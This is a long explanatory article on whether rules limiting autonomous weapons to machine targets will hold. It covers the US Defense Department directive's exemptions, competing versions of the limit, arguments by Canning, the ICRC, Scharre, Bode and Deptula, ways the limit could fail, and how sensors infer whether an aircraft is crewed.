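# Autonomous weapons limited to machine targets: will the limit hold?

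## What is the exception for machine targets, and what does it allow?

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that US Navy ships carry as a last defence against missiles. Production began in 1978. The Department of Defense fact sheet *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists the jobs the gun combines, which are usually done by separate systems: search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, firing, checking whether the shot has worked, and cease fire. In automatic operation no sailor picks the target or pulls a trigger. The crew has very little time to do either once a missile has got past the fleet's outer defences.

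An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and much of the disagreement concerns weapons that would pick out people to kill. Far fewer critics worry about guns that shoot down missiles. Some policies and treaty proposals therefore let autonomous weapons attack machines with few extra conditions, but either forbid autonomous attacks on people or require more approvals for them. Any such rule is a machine-target limit. Supporters think the line between objects and people is clear enough to last. Sceptics expect the list of permitted targets to grow once armies own the weapons, and other critics think target type is the wrong thing to regulate. What the limit permits depends on its wording, which varies a good deal.

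### Who selects the target

Much of the vocabulary comes from Directive 3000.09, published in 2012, which made the United States the first country with a detailed public policy on autonomy in weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the version publicly available today, although the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. The department sorts weapons mainly by what the operator does and much less by how sophisticated the software is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

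The directive's glossary calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The Phalanx in automatic operation and the Harpy, an Israeli drone that dates from the early 1990s, both fit this definition. The Harpy can circle over an area for up to nine hours. When it detects a signal that matches its stored library of enemy radars, it dives on the source. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Gregory Allen used the Harpy to argue that a weapon can be fully autonomous with ordinary software and no machine learning.

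An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop, in the department's words, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The operator has only a veto, so the weapon fires if the operator does nothing.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only those targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and guide a missile to its target. A Phalanx with its current radar and gun would be semi-autonomous if it displayed the incoming missile and waited for a sailor to select it.

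Real weapons move between these categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril has marketed it with a supervising operator, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement. The Altius could therefore be an autonomous weapon, but it reportedly runs as a semi-autonomous one because its makers and users have chosen to run it that way.

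The term "specific target group" also blurs the border between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The department's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A hypothetical case in Just Security has a brigade launch a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, which raises the question of whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The glossary partly answers this by stating that a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, is not a specific target group, so an order to attack any tank of that model in the valley would make the weapon autonomous. But it doesn't settle whether a dozen scattered tanks are still the formation that the commander selected, and the drones would have trouble telling those tanks from others of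 the same model.

### The exemptions in the 2023 directive

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three top Pentagon officials before formal development starts and again before the military fields it, a process called senior review. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Among other things, they verify that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, that its design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have examined it.

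Four kinds of weapon skip senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons "used to select and engage materiel targets for local defense", when their job is to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on an installation with personnel or on a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that select and engage materiel targets in order to defend deployed vehicles or vessels that are themselves remotely piloted or autonomous.
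4. Autonomous weapons that use only "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets". A jammer would be an example.

The second exemption covers the Phalanx, and its scope depends mostly on the word "materiel". The glossary cites the Pentagon's general dictionary of military terms for the definition. In ordinary military usage, materiel is equipment, as distinct from personnel. But equipment often has personnel inside it, and the directive does not require the target to be empty. The department built the Phalanx to stop cruise missiles and fixed-wing aircraft, and the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a later fact file, still lists aircraft among its targets. A piloted jet diving on a destroyer is therefore a materiel target, and the pilot's presence does not trigger senior review.

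The other conditions narrow the exemption considerably. A person must be able to stop the weapon, and the weapon must be intercepting an attack that is either too fast for a deliberate human response or too large for people to handle target by target. "Local defense" ties the weapon to the thing it protects. The tie is fairly loose, because the glossary doesn't define "local" and the department also counts "networked defense", in which the gun or launcher stands away from the installation it guards. The Harpy still falls outside the exemption. A radar is materiel, but a drone that searches for radars over enemy territory isn't intercepting an attack on a base.

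In the third exemption, the phrase "remotely piloted or autonomous" describes the vehicles being defended, not the target, which may again have a crew. Unlike the second exemption, the third does not require that the defence be local, or that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack. Suppose that a supervised autonomous weapon escorts a group of drones and destroys an air-defence radar that is guiding missiles towards them. The text does not settle whether the weapon was defending the drones or carrying out an ordinary offensive strike, and lawyers could argue either.

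The first exemption does not restrict the type of target. A soldier who selects one enemy soldier on a screen and fires a homing munition at him is using a semi-autonomous weapon, so no senior review is required. The definition of a specific target group lists only machines as examples, but it does not limit the group to machines.

All four exemptions depend on how the department intends to use a weapon. A gun that could track and shoot a running man is exempt as long as it is intended for use against incoming missiles. Two provisions guard against unnoticed changes in use. Acquisition rules must require a written record that a weapon was found exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders in the field need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the four exemptions. A weapon that has already passed senior review needs a new one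 if its "intended target sets" change substantially.

Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review, and they must still be designed to allow for human judgment. But that requirement does not mean a person has to approve each attack (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A person has to assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

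### Attacks on people need approval, and the US text does not forbid them

An autonomous weapon that targets infantry is not exempt, so the military may build and field it only if senior officials review and approve it. The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a ban, reads the directive the same way and counts this among its main faults. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", although a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. The directive does not cover mines, which kill people without anyone selecting the victim.

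American officers have misunderstood this more than once. Allen collected two cases from 2021, when the 2012 version of the directive was in force. Colonel Marc Pelini, who managed requirements at the Pentagon's joint office for defence against drones, said that policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. There was no such rule, and the department had expressly exempted the category of weapons his office worked on from senior review. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a lethal effect on another human required a human in the decision. He described this as "well within our current policies", which allowed such a requirement but did not impose it.

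These mistakes affect how long the limit might last. Some of the restraint that officers showed in 2021 came from a mistaken belief about the rules. Such a belief can hold back a weapons programme for years, as Pelini's seems to have done with counter-drone autonomy, but it can disappear as soon as somebody reads the rules. Murray was also stating a personal limit, which might remain after the mistake was corrected.

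Little public evidence shows how strict senior review is in practice. In 2022 CSIS reported that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through it, which Allen took as perhaps the strongest proof of its rigour. It could equally mean that nobody had needed to try. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to undergo the review, as one would expect if everything in service was semi-autonomous or defensive. When Human Rights Watch and other groups asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The directive revised that month came with a flow chart and a working group to advise on which weapons need review. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense (2023), a trade news site, thought that this turned a vague process into one that an office could follow, without adding any major limit on what it could develop.

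So the American line determines which weapons need extra approval. An autonomous weapon that attacks people would not break the rule if the right officials had approved it, and outsiders might learn of it only later, if at all. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report every year, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

### Three versions of the limit

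People who speak of limiting autonomous weapons to machines may have any of three rules in mind.

The first is that no person may be selected as a target. People could still die if they are inside or beside what the weapon hits.

The second rule allows the weapon to attack only materiel, whether or not anyone is aboard. Unlike the first rule, which starts from a prohibition, it starts from a list of what is permitted.

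The third rule allows attacks only on uncrewed machines, such as missiles and drones. A fighter aircraft qualifies only if the weapon or its operator can establish that the cockpit is empty.

The table applies each rule to five targets. The last column shows whether the 2023 US directive would require senior review for an operator-supervised weapon that selected and destroyed the target.

| Target | Rule 1: no person selected | Rule 2: materiel only, crewed or not | Rule 3: uncrewed machines only | US senior review? |
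|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile flying at a ship | May attack | May attack | May attack | No |
| Attack drone diving on a base | May attack | May attack | May attack | No |
| Radar with operators inside | May attack | May attack | May not | Yes, in most cases |
| Crewed tank | May attack | May attack | May not | Yes, unless it is part of a fast or massed attack on what the weapon defends |
| Infantryman | May not | May not | May not | Yes |

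The first two rules give the same answer in every row, which is a large part of why people confuse them. In less clear cases, their answers can differ. The first rule permits an attack on a bridge because a bridge is not a person, but the second may not, because a bridge is not clearly materiel. A soldier who flies small drones from a trench holds a transmitter, and a weapon could home in on its signal much as the Harpy homes in on a radar. The transmitter is equipment, which satisfies the second rule. But the soldier is holding it, and most people would say that the weapon had selected him. A motorcycle with a rider raises the same problem.

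The third rule differs from the first two much more than they differ from each other. A weapon that complies with either of the first two may still kill a radar crew or a tank crew. Only the third is meant to ensure that an attack that goes as planned kills nobody in the target, and even then debris or a miss can kill a bystander. The third rule is also the hardest for a weapon to meet, since a camera can identify a tank by its shape, but the shape is very little help in determining whether people are inside.

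The 2012 text used the first rule, which excludes the selection of humans as targets. The 2023 directive uses the second, and only as a test for exemption. In June 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which would put the "materiel targets" wording into law. Their version of the main exemption leaves out the words "local defense" and the requirement that the weapon protect a place or platform with people in it. The Senate Armed Services Committee largely followed their bill in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

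The first rule is the one campaigners want in a treaty. Human Rights Watch proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, and many governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross support such a ban in some form. Human Rights Watch separates anti-personnel systems, which target people, from anti-materiel systems, which do not. A weapon that attacks crewed tanks is presumably anti-materiel, so this ban would not cover it, but the proposal would still require "meaningful human control", as it does for every autonomous weapon. The American exemption has no such requirement, so campaigners and Pentagon lawyers could agree that a crewed tank is a machine target but disagree about most of what should happen before the weapon fires.

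Neither the directive, nor the Senate bill, nor the campaigners' treaty proposal uses the third rule. A base might buy a supervised gun to shoot down attack drones and, in practice, never fire it at anything with a person aboard. If the base later decided to use the gun against piloted helicopters attacking it, lawyers and testers would have to examine the change, but the directive would not require senior review, because the helicopters would be materiel targets like the drones.

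## Why might the limit hold, slip, or miss the point?

An early proposal for a machine-target limit came from John Canning, who wanted more autonomy in weapons and in 2006 was an engineer at the US Navy's Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia. At the time, an operator had to approve each armed robot's shots so that it would not kill somebody by accident. This made robots slow and expensive to use in large numbers. Canning's *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* suggested that the military "let the machines target other machines" and "let men target men". Robots would find and destroy weapons by themselves, and a remote operator would take over whenever the target was a person.

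### A line that armies might keep

Canning thought existing weapons, such as the Phalanx and the CAPTOR mine, had already set a legal precedent. The CAPTOR, in service from 1979 to 2000, ignored surface ships and released a homing torpedo when it heard a submarine. Canning described such weapons as attacking the bow or the arrow but not the archer, which is a little misleading because a submarine has a crew. Canning acknowledged that people might die when their weapons were attacked, so the proposal ruled out only selecting people as targets.

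The law of war did not require even that much. Canning's slides quote a US Air Force lawyer, Major Craig Burton, who said that in many situations a soldier may lawfully shoot at the gun, the person holding it, or both. Canning wanted a voluntary restriction, partly because it might overcome political objections to armed robots.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions, drew a similar line because it wanted less autonomy in weapons. In May 2021 the ICRC asked governments for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that attack people, as well as those whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit how long they operate, over how large an area and in what surroundings, and would require a person to supervise them and be able to switch them off. It could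 also limit their targets to "military objectives by nature".

A tank, a warship or a military radar is a military objective by nature, meaning that it is military whatever anyone is doing with it. A hotel is a military objective only while troops are using it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that someone who switches on an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, and so has to judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. That is feasible if the legal status of the targets is unlikely to change in the meantime. A tank will probably still be a lawful target in an hour, but a soldier can be wounded or surrender within seconds, and it is then illegal to attack him. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it and fire. Even governments disagree about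 what a white flag means, with the United States and Canada treating it as an offer to talk and France and Belgium treating it as surrender.

Paul Scharre, a former US soldier at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in Foreign Affairs (2024) that a ban on all autonomous weapons was unlikely because their military value was too great, and that a ban without the major military powers would be meaningless. The United States and Russia both opposed a total ban. Scharre proposed, among other measures, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Many fighters wear no uniform, and software would struggle to tell a combatant with a rifle from a farmer protecting his land. Scharre judged that the harm from these weapons could far exceed their military value.

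These arguments suggest two reasons why the limit might last. Armies badly need autonomy against missiles but need it less against infantry, where an operator more often has time to check the target, so they would give up fairly little under a rule that allows autonomous missile defence. It is also easier to agree on whether a target is a missile or a person than on whether human control was "meaningful", which makes it easier to notice a breach and condemn the government responsible.

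The ICRC adds that armies mostly keep within this limit already. Apart from mines, they typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and a person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. A treaty agreed now would therefore ban few existing weapons. Governments have also accepted similar bans before. For example, the ban on lasers designed to blind people left them free to build lasers that damage equipment.

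Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, thought Canning's limit would fail on a real battlefield. He objected that a robot cannot aim at a rifle without aiming at the person holding it, and that it may not be able to tell a weapon from something harmless. He imagined a little girl pointing her ice cream at a robot to share it.

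Canning's partial answer was that the robots would carry loudspeakers and non-lethal devices to persuade enemies to drop their weapons, and would then destroy the weapons. An enemy who kept his weapon would have chosen to die. But this doesn't help the girl, who would not understand the warning. The ICRC's list does better because its targets, such as tanks and warships, are not carried by a person. One of its examples is a weapon that recognises a type of military submarine by its sound, shape and direction of travel, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match. A weapon that recognised utility trucks taken over by soldiers would be much more dangerous, because fleeing civilians drive similar trucks. But a list this narrow excludes rifles and other small arms, so a robot limited to it would be of little use against infantry.

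Scharre's claim that autonomous attacks on people have low military value is harder to defend, partly because of Foreign Affairs' reporting on Ukraine. Both sides there use small drones against soldiers as well as vehicles. Each side also hunts the other's drone operators, because a remotely piloted drone is useless without its pilot. Jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, which an autonomous drone does not need. So an army has much the same reason to want autonomy against people as against vehicles.

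A defender of the limit can reply that an operator could select the soldier while the link still works and leave the drone to finish the attack. A ban on autonomous attacks on people would not cover such a drone, because it is semi-autonomous. The army would lose only the ability to send drones to look for people no operator has seen. That loss is small if jamming starts in the last few hundred metres, but large if it covers the whole route.

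Enemies would also find it hard to check whether the other side was keeping to the limit. Whether a drone attacks tanks or people may depend on its target library, the stored signatures or images it is built to recognise, and an outsider cannot see that from the airframe. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Scharre described a similar problem with promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missile silos, but to verify such a promise they would have to examine software and procedures. Scharre thought a country could manage without proof if it would keep the rule for its own reasons anyway. This helps only if armies see little value in autonomous attacks on people, so it depends on the same doubtful estimate.

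Progress in AI may also weaken the case for the limit. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that software would probably become better than people at telling a rifle from a rake in a dark alley. Deciding whether the person with the rifle is an enemy is much harder, since civilians in some places carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits. But if software learns to do that too, arguments based on what machines cannot do will weaken.

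*Targeting people* (2019), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, lists among its concerns the risk of hitting the wrong people and how and why a person comes to be a target. The second is a moral objection that would remain even if the weapon never made a mistake.

### How practice could lower the standard

Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, studies how armies come to see a way of using weapons as normal. For Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021), Bode and Tom Watts examined 28 air defence systems. They also analysed well-known failures in which air defences shot down three airliners between 1988 and 2020, and friendly aircraft in two incidents in 2003. They concluded that automation has, under some conditions, made human control over particular shots increasingly meaningless.

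Engineers gradually automated one task after another, and the operators who had once worked the system ended up watching it. According to Drone Wars UK, the roles left to them are "minimal but at the same time impossibly complex". An operator may have seconds to decide whether the computer has made a mistake, while understanding little about how it reached its conclusion and knowing too little about what is happening outside.

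Bode argues that armies made a smaller human role seem appropriate by designing the systems, training people to run them and using them. Nobody announced a new standard, and diplomats discussing autonomous weapons mostly ignored the change, though a few mentioned it with approval. The Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, reports from a Bode lecture that the diplomats' reaction helped to validate the new standard without anyone having examined it. The University of Southern Denmark (2021) warns in its summary of the research that if this continues, it will undermine any treaty that tries to require meaningful human control.

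Bode's argument is about human control, but it can be extended fairly easily to target types. Canning cited existing defences as a precedent, and the ICRC bases its proposed ban partly on what armies do now. If current practice sets the standard, the standard will change when practice does. A crew used to letting a gun select which missiles to fire at may not find it strange to let it select helicopters too.

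A rule that no weapon may select a person would not have prevented any of the five incidents that Bode and Watts studied. The victims were aboard aircraft, which weapons could still select under such a rule.

A reviewer for the US Air Force's Air University Press found "several problems" in a book-length version of the argument, starting with the case studies. Five disasters are a poor sample because they don't show how often an operator noticed an error and held fire, which seldom makes the news. In the airliner cases, people also made the decision to shoot, so a sceptic could blame bad judgement rather than automation.

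Much of the evidence comes from disasters. As Bode explained in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, failures often make armies more open, because more people speak up and more reports appear about how the systems worked. Bode and Watts could also reply that a person who fires because of what a screen shows has not exercised much control. Their cases make it plausible that supervision can become hollow, but they don't establish how often it has.

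Governments have meanwhile become more willing to promise human control. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) describes the explicit commitment to it as a soft legal norm, a standard that states repeat without being strictly bound by it. Declarations may therefore be getting stronger while practice gets weaker. The declarations are also quite vague. A US-led one calls for senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of military AI, which they could do without anyone looking at a particular target.

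Official wording on human control can also change. The Pentagon deleted several references to "control" when it revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023. According to Human Rights Watch, an official told campaigners at a briefing that the deletions were for technical accuracy and that the requirement for human judgment remained.

Competition could speed up the drift. In Foreign Affairs, Scharre predicts that armies that automate their search for targets will force their rivals to do the same, with less human control each time. The ICRC sees signs that practice is already loosening, including a broadening range of targets and offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. The ICRC, whose proposal for a limit is the best known, therefore shares much of the sceptics' diagnosis and gives it as a reason to write the limit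 into law soon.

### Four ways the limit can fail

A limit can give way through widening, reuse, repeal or misidentification. The differences matter because a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

Widening means that the people in charge of the rule expand its definition of permitted targets. A list that starts with missiles and drones might grow to cover piloted aircraft, then military trucks, then any vehicle that carries troops. Each addition can look small and sensible, and the public may not notice that the rule has changed because its name stays the same.

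Reuse means using the same hardware or software against another kind of target. Canning's own proposal shows how easy this could be. Its robots would have a "Dial-a-Level" control for switching between attacking machines autonomously and attacking people under an operator's control. Such a robot can already find, follow and shoot a person, and the requirement for an operator is a setting that a commander under pressure could ask an engineer to change. Something similar may have happened with early armed drones. Human Rights Watch mentions the criticism that they escaped proper review because they first entered service unarmed, for surveillance.

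Repeal means a government openly drops the rule or leaves the treaty. It might do so because it is losing a war or believes its enemy never kept the rule. Because repeal is public, legislators and allies can at least object before the weapons change.

A weapon can break the limit by misidentifying a target, even if nobody has decided to change the rule. If only uncrewed targets are allowed, a weapon that mistook a piloted light aircraft for a drone would break the limit. Enemies have reasons to cause such mistakes. Canning worried that they would trick robots into killing the wrong people, and that political support could then vanish almost instantly. Canning wanted the robots to record their sensor data as evidence.

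Writers on technology use the term "scope creep" for the gradual expansion of a system's use beyond the purpose for which people accepted it. Widening and reuse fit that description. Misidentification does not, but it can lead to widening. Suppose a gun cannot reliably tell crewed aircraft from uncrewed ones. Its owners can switch it off whenever crewed aircraft might be nearby, which makes it much less useful, or they can decide that crewed aircraft are acceptable targets too.

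### Arguments that target type is the wrong test

Some people doubt that this is the right thing to worry about. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, argues that the existing law of armed conflict and careful human judgment are enough. The US government has taken a similar position in international talks, opposing a new treaty and offering voluntary commitments instead. For all types of target, its directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate" judgment over the use of force.

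A limit based on target type alone ignores where a weapon is used. A drone that hunts radars endangers few bystanders over open sea but many over a city, where a radar may stand beside a block of flats. The limit treats both flights alike. It also forbids an autonomous gun from firing on soldiers in a fenced strip that no civilian can enter, although that may be less dangerous to civilians than either flight. Supporters of a ban would point out that soldiers in the strip can still be wounded or surrender.

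Critics of the American approach think that "appropriate" leaves too much open. Human Rights Watch complains that the directive does not explain what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides. The ICRC raises a more basic problem, which is that whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it. That person therefore lacks much of the context that their judgment would have to fit.

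*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018), which draws partly on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, offers a possible answer. NATO treats targeting as a six-phase cycle. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets before the cycle begins. The commander then turns political aims into military tasks, and staff analyse, check and rank possible targets before anyone chooses a weapon. Intelligence personnel arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of the work. People have therefore made many of the important decisions long before the weapon selects anything, and Ekelhof wants the debate to focus on autonomous targeting instead of autonomous weapons.

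This exposes a gap in the machine-target limit. If software produces a list of people to attack and an officer approves each name after a quick look, no autonomous weapon is involved, so the limit does not apply, even though a machine has done most of the selecting. The ICRC leaves such software outside the scope of its position paper on autonomous weapons. Ekelhof's account also has a gap. It describes planned operations by large Western headquarters, but a platoon that launches a drone over the next trench does not go through such an elaborate process.

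Deptula goes further and argues that autonomous weapons may spare people. Deptula commanded the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, where the Iraqi army had placed anti-aircraft weapons close to sites protected by the law of war. The force attacked those weapons with accurate bombs that contained no explosive. Deptula expects autonomy to continue this trend. Sensors and software could identify targets more accurately, and uncrewed aircraft could circle for longer before anyone had to act. Software also doesn't get hungry, tired or vengeful. If autonomous weapons do spare people, a ban on autonomous attacks on people might lead to more deaths, because armies would use cruder weapons instead.

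The Iraqi example shows only that accurate guidance saves lives when people have chosen the target well. An autonomous weapon could hit the wrong target just as accurately. Deptula also writes that autonomous weapons are "not indiscriminate", since by definition they select targets. But the legal test is whether a weapon can be directed at a particular military objective, and a weapon that selects badly would fail it. Still, the fair comparison is with real soldiers, who also make terrible mistakes. Settling the matter would require error rates for both in similar fighting, and Deptula gives none.

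Campaigners want the ban on targeting people, but they fear that governments will then treat the problem of weapons that target objects as solved. Article 36 presents the ban as one part of a wider set of rules, and Human Rights Watch wants meaningful human control over weapons that attack objects too. The ICRC's reasons for restricting these weapons are that a civilian vehicle can match the profile of a military one, that enemies can hack or deceive a weapon, and that two autonomous weapons can react to each other in ways neither designer foresaw. If a commander activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could be expected to trigger it, the attack is indiscriminate and therefore illegal, even though no one meant to target a person.

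Each extra condition makes the rule more complicated. When the ICRC published its position, Scharre told Defense One (2021) to expect arguments over what terms such as "unpredictable autonomous weapon" mean. Campaigners can reasonably answer that a clear rule isn't worth much if it draws the line in the wrong place. But the two sides are closer than they sound. Scharre also wants limits on the area, time and targets of any autonomous attack, and Human Rights Watch concedes that the American exemption for defence against fast or massed attacks "may be legitimate".

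The argument about escalation applies even to the strictest version of the limit, which allows attacks only on uncrewed machines. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone over the Strait of Hormuz. In 2023 a Russian fighter interfered with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and caused it to crash. Operators were flying both drones remotely, so people could decide how to respond. Scharre asks in Foreign Affairs what would happen if such a drone were autonomous and programmed to fire back. It could turn an incident into an exchange of fire before anyone had made a decision. Leaders would then have to explain to an angry rival that they had not intended the attack. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, Scharre said that an accident of this kind would probably not start a war but could make a crisis much harder to calm.

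Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, worry about how autonomous weapons affect leaders' decisions to go to war. If machines replace soldiers, fewer of the attacker's troops die, and the attack is easier to justify at home. Small conflicts between well-matched powers become more likely, and any of them may escalate. On this view, a rule that limits autonomous weapons to fighting other machines could make war more tempting because it works as intended.

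But a government may also find it easier to back down when it has lost only equipment. After Iran destroyed the Global Hawk, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing about 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. Machines could make clashes more frequent but each clash less likely to spread. Scharre's remedy is an agreement on how autonomous drones should behave near each other, modelled on a 1972 agreement that reduced incidents between the American and Soviet navies. It would supplement a machine-target limit.

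### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is moral, and no evidence will settle whether it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill, but much of the rest depends on facts.

If weapons that armies bought for use against machines have attacked only machines for decades, Bode's account of drifting standards may be right about supervision but wrong about targets. If they have also attacked other targets, it matters whether the change came through widening, reuse, repeal or misidentification.

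Scharre's proposal depends on armies gaining little from weapons that pick out people by themselves, compared with having operators select the people first. Heavy jamming is the hardest test of this, because it cuts off the operator when the army most wants one.

If a weapon's sensors cannot tell whether anyone is aboard its target, governments could sincerely adopt an uncrewed-only rule and still break it regularly.

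The limit may have held so far because the technology was poor, rather than because of the rule. An army that has no weapon able to recognise enemy soldiers gives up nothing by promising not to use one. If that is why the limit held, decades of restraint are weak evidence of what armies will do as the software improves.

If Deptula is right that autonomous weapons hit the wrong people less often than soldiers do in comparable fighting, the limit would lead to more deaths, and governments would find it harder to defend.

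When machines destroy machines, do governments usually retaliate? Neither the 2019 incident nor the 2023 one led to war, but people were flying both drones.

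## How does a weapon decide that no one is aboard?

At the distances where air defences open fire, a weapon can rarely detect whether an aircraft has a pilot aboard. Its sensors measure how strongly the aircraft reflects radar, how it moves, what it transmits and, if a camera is close enough, what it looks like. Software infers the aircraft's type from these measurements. The weapon treats the aircraft as empty because its designers or owners assumed that all aircraft of that type fly empty.

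A weapon can kill people by mistake even if its software works perfectly, because somebody may be aboard a vehicle that it has correctly labeled a "drone". In the best-known disasters, however, a crewed aircraft was given the wrong label.

### From an echo to a shot

A radar-guided gun that guards an airfield, for example, sends out radio pulses and picks up the energy that bounces back from whatever they hit. Engineers set a threshold for how much an echo must stand out from the background before the software records a detection. A low threshold allows the radar to detect small drones sooner, but it also causes more false detections from birds, treetops and noise.

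One detection gives little more than a position. As the radar keeps sweeping, the software links detections that could belong to the same object into a track, which shows its speed, height and direction. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used five-point tracks in *Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer*. They estimate that the software would need ten seconds to label an object if each radar sweep took two seconds. An attack drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in that time.

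The software then classifies the object by comparing its track, and any other evidence, with the categories it has learned and picking the best fit. It can only choose from the categories its designers gave it. If these are "drone" and "bird", it will label a light aircraft as one or the other unless the designers added a category for unrecognised objects.

*Integrated sensing, communications, and identification for low-altitude economy* (2026) distinguishes between identifying what a target is and identifying who it is. An air defence weapon has to do both, since two armies may fly the same model of drone, but neither establishes whether anyone is inside.

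The last step is engagement. The object's type must be in the weapon's target library, and the object must be inside the permitted area and must not have answered with a friendly code. An autonomous weapon can fire once these conditions are met. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator usually selects an object that the software has already labelled. The crew of a Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, sees icons on a screen instead of the aircraft itself. The icons show what the system's computers have concluded, according to MIT Technology Review.

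### What each sensor measures

Radar cross-section measures how large an object appears to a radar, and depends on shape and material as well as size. Small drones and birds have similar cross-sections, according to *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026). The measure easily separates a quadcopter from an airliner, but it is a poor guide to whether a larger aircraft has a crew. The American MQ-9 Reaper drone, for example, has a wingspan of about 20 metres, nearly twice that of a four-seat Cessna.

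Speed and flight path add some information. Drones on autopilot often fly straight while birds wander, but *An Overview of Cellular ISAC for Low-Altitude UAV* (2024) warns that the two can have nearly identical speeds and paths. *Object Identification Under Known Dynamics* (2025) sorted 300 flight paths by type of drone and got 96 per cent right overall, but only 89 per cent for helicopter drones, some of which flew much like quadcopters. A flight path would be even less help in telling a crewed light aircraft from the same model flying empty, since an autopilot can fly both.

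Micro-Doppler is more informative. A moving object changes the frequency of the radar waves that bounce off it, much as a passing siren changes pitch. Spinning rotor blades add small, rapid changes because each blade moves towards the radar and then away from it. According to *Modular Performance Analysis of a Cascaded TDM-MIMO FMCW Radar*, a short-range radar would pick up about four wingbeats from a bird in half a second, but at least 80 rotor cycles from any of three kinds of drone. The software recognised about 95 per cent of birds when the signal was a hundred times stronger than the noise, and 99 per cent when it was stronger still. It was much worse at telling the three kinds of drone apart, with accuracy levelling off near 63 per cent.

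Tong and colleagues point out that micro-Doppler needs a strong echo and a radar that stays on the target for some time, which makes it hard to use at long range. It also detects rotors, which crewed helicopters have too. A large helicopter's blades turn far more slowly than a quadcopter's, so a good radar should distinguish the two. But a light aircraft's propeller turns the same way whether or not anyone is aboard.

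Radio signals are the closest thing to direct evidence that a drone's pilot is elsewhere, since most remotely piloted drones exchange them with an operator. *Curated Wireless Datasets for Aerial Network Research* (2025) describes software that identified small drones from their signals with 96.3 per cent accuracy when the signal was strong and there was no interference, but less accurately as the signal weakened. *Classification and detection of multiple UAVs using rational Gaussian wavelet neural networks* (2026) lists two kinds of drone that this method cannot identify: autonomous drones and those steered through an optical fibre. Both are useful where jamming is heavy, so jamming encourages armies to use drones that do not emit the best available evidence that no one is aboard.

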